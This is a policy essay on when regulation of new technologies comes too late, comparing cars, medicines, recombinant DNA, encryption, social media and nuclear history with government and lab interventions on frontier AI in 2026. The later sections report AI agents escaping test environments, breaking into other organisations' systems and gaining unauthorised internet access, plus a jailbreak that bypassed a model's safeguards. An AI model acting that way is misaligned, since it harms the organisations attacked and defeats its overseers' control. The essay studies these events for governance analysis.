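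Examples of successful regulation have the same problem. People who want a treaty on climate or AI often cite the Montreal Protocol because it worked, but its helpful conditions all occurred together, so nobody can tell from this one case which were necessary. A fairer test would start with a list made in advance, such as every chemical that scientists had publicly identified as a serious hazard by 1974, and count how many of those chemicals governments later withdrew.

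## The record of regulation in other fast-moving fields

Past cases that differ in timing and result can show when it matters that regulation came late. The table compares eight fields.

| Field | First major rules | What prompted them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (US) | 1966, about 70 years after the first sales | Rising deaths, a book and Senate hearings | Effective |
| Medicines (US) | 1938 and 1962, after a weak law of 1906 | A poisonous medicine, then birth defects abroad | Effective, at some cost in new drugs |
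| Recombinant DNA | 1974 to 1976, two years after the first experiments | Scientists' own worries | No known accident; soon relaxed |
| Digital home taping (US) | 1992, five years after the first recorders | Record companies' fear of copying | Obsolete within a decade |
| Strong encryption (US) | Cold War export controls, already in force | Fears of police and intelligence agencies | Mostly abandoned in 2000 |
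| Social media | Mostly after 2016 | Election interference, teenagers' mental health | Disputed |
| Nuclear weapons | A failed plan in 1946, a treaty in 1968 | Hiroshima, then the spread of bombs | Partial success |
| Nuclear power (US) | 1950s, much stricter from about 1970 | Fear of accidents | Few plants, at high cost |

### Cars and medicines

For decades American carmakers supported better roads and more skilful drivers but thought safety features did not sell cars, according to the Federal Highway Administration. Senate hearings on traffic safety began in March 1965. That November the campaigner Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, in which he accused carmakers of putting style before safety. On 9 September 1966, after about 1.5 million Americans had died in crashes, President Johnson signed a law allowing the government to set vehicle safety standards.

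The traffic death rate fell from 5.50 per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to 1.10 in 2025, according to *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the standards. This decline doesn't prove that the law worked, because the rate had been falling faster before 1966, by about 3.2 per cent a year on average from 24.09 in 1921, compared with about 2.7 per cent a year afterward. The best sign of an effect in the raw figures is that the rate had been rising for five years before the law and then began to fall again.

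Studies of individual safety devices give better evidence. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. But carmakers fitted some of the equipment voluntarily, so *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) separates out the effect of the legal requirements. Those requirements cost $586 billion and produced benefits of $10.9 trillion, or nearly $19 for every dollar spent. Much of that total is the value assigned to life and health themselves, but the economic savings alone, such as avoided medical bills and lost work, were almost four times the cost. NHTSA was evaluating its own rules, but its estimates would have to be wrong by a large factor for the costs to have exceeded the benefits.

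The best-known objection to car safety rules is that drivers who feel protected take more risks. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman recalls his 1975 finding that the 1966 rules led to more but milder accidents and did not change the number of drivers killed. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the protection from the safety devices far outweighed it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no riskier driving. Peltzman still defends the theory, but he now calls his study "primitive" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it.

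A single disaster ended years of delay in US drug regulation. The FDA asked for a complete revision of the 1906 drug law in 1933. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that legislators had resolved most of their disagreements by 1937, but the bill was stuck in Congress. Then a company sold an antibacterial drug, sulfanilamide, dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and 107 people died. No law had required the company to test it for safety. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the firm's only offence was calling the medicine an "elixir", a term reserved for drugs containing alcohol. The FDA notes that in June 1938 Congress passed a law that for the first time required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it.

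That law helped prevent a second disaster in the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA official, did not trust the safety data for the sedative thalidomide and kept asking for more, as Global Health NOW describes. The manufacturer withdrew its application after doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs work.

The 1962 law also showed that a late rule can apply to products already on sale. In 1966 the FDA commissioned a review of 4,000 drugs that it had approved since 1938 on safety alone, and reviewers eventually judged about 1,000 of them ineffective. But the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after 1962, and Peltzman blamed the law. Some of the missing drugs would presumably have been useless, but others might have saved lives.

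### Recombinant DNA and home taping

Biologists set limits on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, almost as soon as they could make it. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined the DNA of two viruses in 1972. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One might have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would have used DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours.

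About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated risk. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made similar precautions a condition of its grants. Its guidelines set out four levels of laboratory containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms. Riskier experiments also had to use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. The NIH prohibited a few experiments.

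Researchers then tested whether their fears were justified. In one experiment, government scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found the result far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to this research.

The guidelines delayed some projects by a few years. It is hard to say what they achieved, because the experiments turned out to be safer than people had feared. But they were a reasonable precaution, and the NIH could loosen them without an act of Congress. This made them similar to the adjustable limit in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model. Congress considered several bills on the subject in 1977 and passed none, and a statute would have been harder to relax.

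The pause was easier than a similar one for frontier AI would be, because most of the American laboratories relied on the same public funder and few of the scientists yet had commercial products at stake. The organisers at Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 but went on to use genetic engineering in a secret weapons programme.

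Congress also acted early on digital home taping, with less success. Japanese companies launched digital audio tape in 1987. It could make near-perfect copies of music, and record companies feared that people would endlessly make copies from other copies. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required digital recorders to include a system that let people copy an original but not the copy. It also imposed a royalty on recorders and blank media.

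The act did not cover general-purpose computers. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that a portable MP3 player was not covered either, because it copied its music from a computer's hard drive. The file-sharing service Napster began the same year.

Winter and Bullock contrast the act with the US government's hands-off approach to the early internet, which they think has held up better. But the DNA guidelines came even earlier and also held up well. Congress described a particular type of machine in a statute, while the NIH described a hazard and kept revising its description. The two cases suggest that early rules are risky mainly when they are tied to one product and hard to change.

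### Strong encryption in the 1990s

The American government tried to control strong encryption after the methods were already public. Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. The government classed it as a munition and generally allowed exports only of products with keys of up to 40 bits, or about a trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher found one such key in eight days using a network of ordinary workstations and a couple of larger machines. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^26 times as many possibilities, far too many to try them all.

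In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years over possible violations of export rules, then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book. The rules did not stop people from sending books abroad, and anyone who received one could scan the pages and rebuild the program.

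In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise. The chip would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold part of every chip's key so that police with legal authority could listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how someone could use the chip's encryption while blocking police access. Few people bought devices with the chip, since they could get encryption without giving the government a key. In January 2000 the government lifted most of its export restrictions on encryption.

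Governments failed to control encryption software because people could copy it for free and run it on any home computer. American companies also lobbied against the controls because they were losing foreign sales. It isn't clear that this failure harmed society, since strong encryption now protects online banking and shopping, although police still complain about messages they cannot read. It can be good for a regulatory window to close if the proposed rule was bad.

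### Social media and the evidence that delay destroyed

Governments mostly left social media alone for more than a decade after Facebook began in 2004. A 1996 American law, passed before the big platforms existed, protects websites from liability for most of what their users post. Russian interference in the 2016 American election and leaked Facebook research on teenagers in 2021 increased the pressure for new rules. The European Union adopted its Digital Services Act in 2022, the United Kingdom passed its Online Safety Act in 2023, and in December 2025 Australia barred children under 16 from having accounts on most large platforms. That month the European Commission also fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act.

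People disagree about how much harm social media does, so they disagree about whether these rules came too late. Before the 2018 American midterm elections, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to stay off the site for four weeks. The users became slightly happier and less politically polarised, but they knew less about the news. A four-week experiment on adults is weak evidence of how social media affects children who grow up with it.

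Waiting has also made that question harder to answer. Once nearly all teenagers in a country use social media, the few who don't are unusual in other ways, so researchers no longer have a good comparison group. Collingridge expected people to learn about a technology's effects as it spread, but some of the best evidence on social media would have come from a staggered introduction, which nobody required. A government that wants to learn from the early use of AI may have to arrange the comparison before everyone adopts the technology.

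### Nuclear weapons after the Baruch Plan

An opportunity for strong international control can pass and a weaker one can appear later. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to some of them, the shock of the atomic bomb led people to seriously consider proposals between 1944 and 1951 that would normally have seemed naive or extreme.

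The most ambitious official proposal was the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946. An international body would have controlled the raw materials for bombs and had a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. The works that Hatz reviews attribute its failure to Cold War tension, concern about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is in the review, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

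In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries agreed not to build bombs and to accept inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. The treaty is only part of the reason the number stayed low, because many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined but later announced its withdrawal.

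Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean. By that reasoning, a political window can open after the most ambitious version of a policy has failed. But by 1968, governments were no longer pursuing their original aim of preventing a nuclear arms race.

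The late treaty could still work because bomb material remained scarce. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas AI models spread cheaply once someone releases the weights. Attempts to contain nuclear ideas did much worse. Before the war, the physicist Leó Szilárd urged colleagues to keep fission research secret, with limited or ambiguous success, according to Hatz's summary of Katja Grace's account. Soviet spies later penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its strict security. The philosopher Toby Ord infers that AI developers' main ideas would also leak under equally good security, leaving little time for safety work before rivals caught up.

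### What strict rules cost nuclear power

Civilian nuclear power is the strongest example of cautious regulation doing harm. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* reports that safety oversight has made American plants ten times as expensive to build. AI Impacts, which researches the long-term effects of AI, drew on case studies by Jeffrey Heninger. Its catalogue *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the losses from resistance to nuclear power in some countries at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.

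Part of the damage came from lost experience. At first, each doubling of total nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by the same fraction. If that fraction is 20 per cent, for example, three doublings roughly halve the cost and six cut it by about three-quarters. From around 1970, regulation and public opposition made plants more expensive, so companies built fewer of them and learned less about building them cheaply and safely. A rule that prevents further doublings also prevents the savings they would have brought.

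The tenfold figure probably overstates the effect of regulation. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also hurt the American industry in the 1970s. The strictest rules came more than a decade after the first commercial plant opened, so they were not especially early. A bigger problem was that regulators kept adding requirements and seldom removed them, whereas the NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA.

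AI Impacts suggests that one reason for this is that people blame officials for approving something that goes wrong, but give them little credit for good approvals and don't hold them accountable for rejecting something good. An AI licensing agency could have the same incentives. Even so, AI Impacts is unsure how much limits on using AI would slow the development of dangerous systems, because developers may be able to improve such systems with little public use.

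### Larger samples of treaties and technologies

There have been more than 250,000 international treaties, and a few famous ones are weak evidence about the rest. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) collected 224 studies of what treaties had achieved and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders describes a ten-year project that began with 24,096 records from 11 databases.

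Most treaties have failed to achieve their intended effects. Trade and finance treaties were the exception, and treaties with enforcement mechanisms also did better. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* (Poirier and Hoffman) suggests that enforcement could make other treaties more effective, including environmental ones. The Montreal Protocol had such a mechanism, since it restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. The poor record of treaties without enforcement strengthens the case for including verification and penalties in an AI treaty.

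The finding doesn't mean that any particular treaty is likely to fail. Researchers have evaluated only a tiny share of all treaties, and they tend to choose those with good data. Statistical studies are also poor at detecting whether a treaty prevents rare disasters. If a treaty cut the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, any given decade would probably pass without one whether or not the treaty existed, so researchers could not measure the difference.

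AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which people could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Besides nuclear power, Heninger investigated geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to limit global warming, and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. Climate scientists and activists have nevertheless effectively prevented even small experiments.

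Norms among scientists can hold back a valuable technology, at least for a while, but they can also be fragile. After a leading climate researcher broke the taboo on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years. Norms also vary by country, so France built many nuclear plants while Italy banned them.

These cases are weak evidence that AI companies could be persuaded to hold back. AI Impacts set out to find examples of restraint, so its list cannot show how often restraint fails. It also doubts that the people who held back gave up much themselves. For example, faster trials of a covid vaccine might have saved many lives without earning the manufacturer much more money. AI companies, by contrast, expect to keep a large share of the value they create. Many researchers have also already built careers in AI, which makes a taboo harder to establish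 than it was for geoengineering.

### When societies can learn from disaster

Late rules worked for cars and medicines because the harm came in many separate incidents. Each crash gave investigators more evidence that carmakers could use to improve the next model. Regulators could also retrieve a dangerous medicine. In 1937 the FDA sent nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find a poisonous sulfanilamide elixir, and they recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. The remaining few gallons killed 107 people. A recall of downloaded AI weights would recover a far smaller share, and any remaining copy could be used to make more.

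AI Impacts points out that the risks of most past technologies grew with the amount people built. Two nuclear plants, for example, create about twice as much waste as one. If a single AI system could endanger the world, regulators might need to prevent almost every failure. Suppose a safety regime stops 990 of 1,000 dangerous designs. If these were cars, the ten that got through would cause deaths before manufacturers fixed or withdrew them, but if they were AI models capable of causing a global catastrophe, any one of the ten could cause it.

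Many AI harms, however, are more like car crashes. Fraud, bad medical advice and most computer break-ins are frequent and limited in scale, so governments can learn from them and strengthen the rules later. The record of cars and medicines supports incident reporting and gradual correction for these harms. It gives little reason to rely on those methods for a model that could cause irreversible harm before anyone had learned from a smaller accident.

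People don't reliably draw the right lesson from disasters either. AI Impacts says that Chernobyl was a strong argument for designing reactors responsibly, but much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power. Thalidomide was a safety failure because it caused birth defects, yet the main new requirement in 1962 was proof that drugs work. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had already kept the drug off the American market using powers Congress had granted in 1938.

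A disaster does more to improve regulation if a suitable law or agency already exists. After five years of argument, Congress passed the 1938 drug law within about nine months of the first sulfanilamide deaths, largely because it had a bill nearly ready. Paul Wax, who has studied the deaths, told The Scientist it was unfortunate that senators had needed a disaster to act. Passing the law would have taken much longer if they had started drafting it only after the deaths. This supports Winter and Bullock's advice to build expertise early, even for governments that think it is too soon to adopt strict rules.

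### Why training differs from encryption

The failure to contain encryption suggests that open-weight models will also be hard to contain. People can copy the weights as easily as they copied PGP, and a government that asks its own companies to withhold a model cannot stop users from downloading a foreign one. But Zimmermann could write PGP without a data centre, while a training run of 10^26 operations still needs about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. AI Impacts expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better if powerful AI requires large facilities and easily tracked equipment, but warns that a data centre training an AI model may be hard to distinguish from one updating a search engine.

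Training a frontier model therefore has something in common with making bomb material, even though a finished model spreads like software. Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful despite such differences, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The main difference here is how long the scarcity lasts. The amount of enriched uranium needed for a simple bomb has hardly changed since 1945, and scarce material has helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons for eight decades. By the lowest estimate Barnett cites, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a training run that takes 32,000 H100s today would take about 130 in five years. Controls on training could still delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but governments would have far less time than nuclear regulators had to agree on what to do next.

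## What happened when governments and labs intervened in 2025 and 2026

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut foreign users off from two of its models, and within hours nobody could use them. This was the most direct test yet of whether a government could still control a frontier model.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days before the order, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit new models for voluntary review. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that the executive order stated it did not create any mandatory licensing. Then Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) in Fable 5. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), officials asked Anthropic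 to withdraw the models, Dario Amodei refused, and the Commerce Department sent its letter.

The US government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut out everyone.

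The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Outsiders could not judge between these accounts because the government did not publish its evidence.

Anthropic also objected to the standard. It suspects that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, the government would have reason to halt nearly every new release. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked whether officials could now switch off an American laboratory's models whenever someone found a flaw. The objection is reasonable as long as there is no agreement on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. Anthropic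 has since begun to develop a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

White House officials first demanded a guarantee that nobody could bypass the guardrails on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible, but they later accepted less. On 26 June the department let roughly 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff. Anthropic said in a notice, reproduced by Willison (2026), that it would begin restoring access the next day.

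In return, Anthropic added a safeguard that blocked the reported jailbreak, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company failed to keep its commitments.

### A new use of export law

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but this order was broader than any before it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

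Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep goods and technology from the military intelligence services of particular countries, including China and Russia. The order went much further than that purpose suggests, since it also applied to Canadians and Germans.

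The larger legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department told companies that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

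In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the government's position at least plausible. The export rules apply most naturally to model weights, but a control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary customers. The rules also cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include a model's answers about how to carry out a cyberattack. That argument supports blocking dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block them.

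Legion LegalTech, a customer with developers in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's authority. A court often has nothing left to decide once a government withdraws an order, so the case may never settle whether the department had that authority. The department's November rule on renting chips also depends on a new and disputed reading of export law.

The order also reversed the administration's earlier policy. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would drop a Biden-era rule controlling exports of model weights because the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Thirteen months later, it imposed a broader restriction on one company without publishing its reasons. Just Security noted that some people suspected the government of singling out Anthropic because the Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February.

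### What the order could and could not reach

The June order shows that a government can withdraw a hosted model from customers worldwide in a few hours if it can compel the company that runs it. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it affected part of the company's internal work. Rozenshtein pointed out that such restrictions could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

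The letter did not forbid Anthropic to train anything. A similar letter about an unfinished model could slow training by excluding the company's foreign researchers, but American staff could carry on. The government would probably need a different legal power to stop a training run outright.

It also did not affect foreign developers or downloaded weights, so Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released the same month, remained available throughout. Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argued in Lawfare that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls but can regulate AI better at home.

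Governments can sometimes limit a model's release without a formal order. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted American organisations. OpenAI had not planned to restrict them, but it complied. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff in a leaked memo that this was not the company's "preferred" method. OpenAI had good reason to take the request seriously, because a competitor had just lost its two best models.

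### OpenAI's pauses

AI companies have also interrupted their own work, mainly after their models broke into other organisations' computers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then found that its models had breached three organisations during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar disclosures by Meta in August and Google in September. Google disclosed events from May, and did so only after the Wall Street Journal asked.

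On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing development. It had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it was holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI also moved resources to safety work. The large training run began on 28 August.

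The next pause was wider: OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During security tests, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access during frontier training.

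OpenAI did not announce until 23 October that it had restarted training three weeks earlier. The day before the announcement, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, reported finding several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

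OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. Development continued, and by 1 December AISI had tested the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside hacking tests of its models and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. On 30 November, Amodei announced a longer delay, saying the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay was a precaution and not a response to an incident.

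Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It is using the time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve its new model's alignment, or how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and is now moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

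On 4 December the delay was still in force. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue and will recover some of the lost time, and that Amodei has said he will extend the delay if security isn't good enough by January.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay means much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see when it starts. The company had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October, so the news was older than the headlines suggested. Meanwhile, it kept selling new products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November.

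The prospectus also makes it harder to dismiss the delay as publicity. Tech Trenches concedes that misleading investors is legally risky, and therefore believes that Anthropic did postpone something. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of Amodei's announcement. Funds that track MSCI's indexes had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence that investors liked the delay, but investors evidently did not see it as a disaster.

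### Would an imposed pause be feasible?

The companies' pauses show that a developer can stop a frontier training run, fix problems and restart without ruining its business, which answers the most basic objection to a mandatory pause. But these companies chose for themselves when to stop, what to exempt and when it was safe enough to resume. A government would have to settle those questions with companies that might disagree.

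Defining the pause would be difficult. Anthropic has delayed pretraining but allows smaller experiments, while OpenAI's September pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of its best models. A law that stopped only one of these activities would let a company make progress through the others. A ban on pretraining alone, for example, would not prevent gains like those Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3.

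Someone would also have to check that the work had stopped. A company that a government has forced to pause may have a strong reason to cheat, unlike one that wants to pause. Inspectors could not tell from power use alone whether a data centre was training a model or serving customers, so they would need records of what its chips were doing. METR's and Redwood's work at OpenAI suggests that outsiders can find problems when a company lets them in.

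Competition limits how long a company will pause alone. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of a lead of that size if research stopped completely during the delay. A domestic law could keep American rivals from overtaking a company that paused, but it would not bind Chinese developers.

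Amodei still thinks stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious. The companies' actions in 2026 don't settle this dispute, because no Chinese developer took part and the longest pause so far has lasted only weeks.

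### The European Union's first requests

The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models that the law treats as posing systemic risk received extra questions. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that signed the Commission's Code of Practice.

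The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office considered the documents insufficient. On 6 November the office asked both companies how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe.

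Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents as the law requires. She still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Developers can't report incidents they don't know about, so a duty to report works only if they also monitor their models closely.

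The AI Act has exemptions for research, and some lawyers argue that it doesn't apply to models a company is still testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the European market, as in the Hugging Face case. In *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, Punto Informatico expects this broad reading to lead to legal disputes. Even if the Commission wins them, it could enforce the rules only after a model had escaped.

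By 4 December the Commission had issued no fines over these incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though it might wait until January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales, and the AI Act also lets the Commission restrict or recall a general-purpose model on the European market. The Commission has a clearer legal power to withdraw a model than the US government had in June, but it moved much more slowly and was still assessing the companies' answers more than three months after its first requests.

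### State laws and China's rules

California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Developers must publish safety frameworks and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to a public authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation.

The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls counts only if its behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody reported injuries from the summer's break-ins, so a company could argue that it had no duty to report many of them. Lehane proposed filling part of this gap by requiring developers to promptly notify any organisation whose systems their models break into, even during testing.

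New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. OpenAI supported all three laws.

China regulates the release of AI services to the public more strictly. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. The 2023 rules require training data to come from lawful sources. They exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public. Beijing designed the 2023 rules largely to control the content chatbots produce, so they show that a government can check models before launch, but not that these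 checks would catch dangerous capabilities.

### Voluntary review and the White House accord

The June executive order asked companies to give the American government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The government would test the model against classified benchmarks, but the order did not let officials block its release. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the White House had shown companies draft standards by late July but had not published them. It had also opened "Gold Eagle", a centre that helps government agencies and companies fix software flaws found by AI. The director of the government's testing centre left in July after three months in the job.

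On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the agreement morally binding, but it has no legal force. A regulator might still penalise a company for deceiving customers about whether it kept its promises, but this protection would be much weaker than a law requiring the company to act safely.

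The table compares how far each measure reaches.

| Measure | Training | Internal use | Release | Disclosure | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order to Anthropic | No | Foreign staff only | Yes | No | Yes, until 30 June |
| EU AI Act | Duty to notify; research exemption disputed | Disputed | Yes, including recall | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | No | Risk summaries to the state | Report at release | Yes | Yes |
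| China's generative AI rules | Rules on data | Mostly exempt | Assessment before some public launches | Registration and labels | Yes |
| June executive order | No | No | Review beforehand | To the government | No |
| White House accord | Company's own controls | Company's own controls | Company's own controls | To an outside auditor | No |

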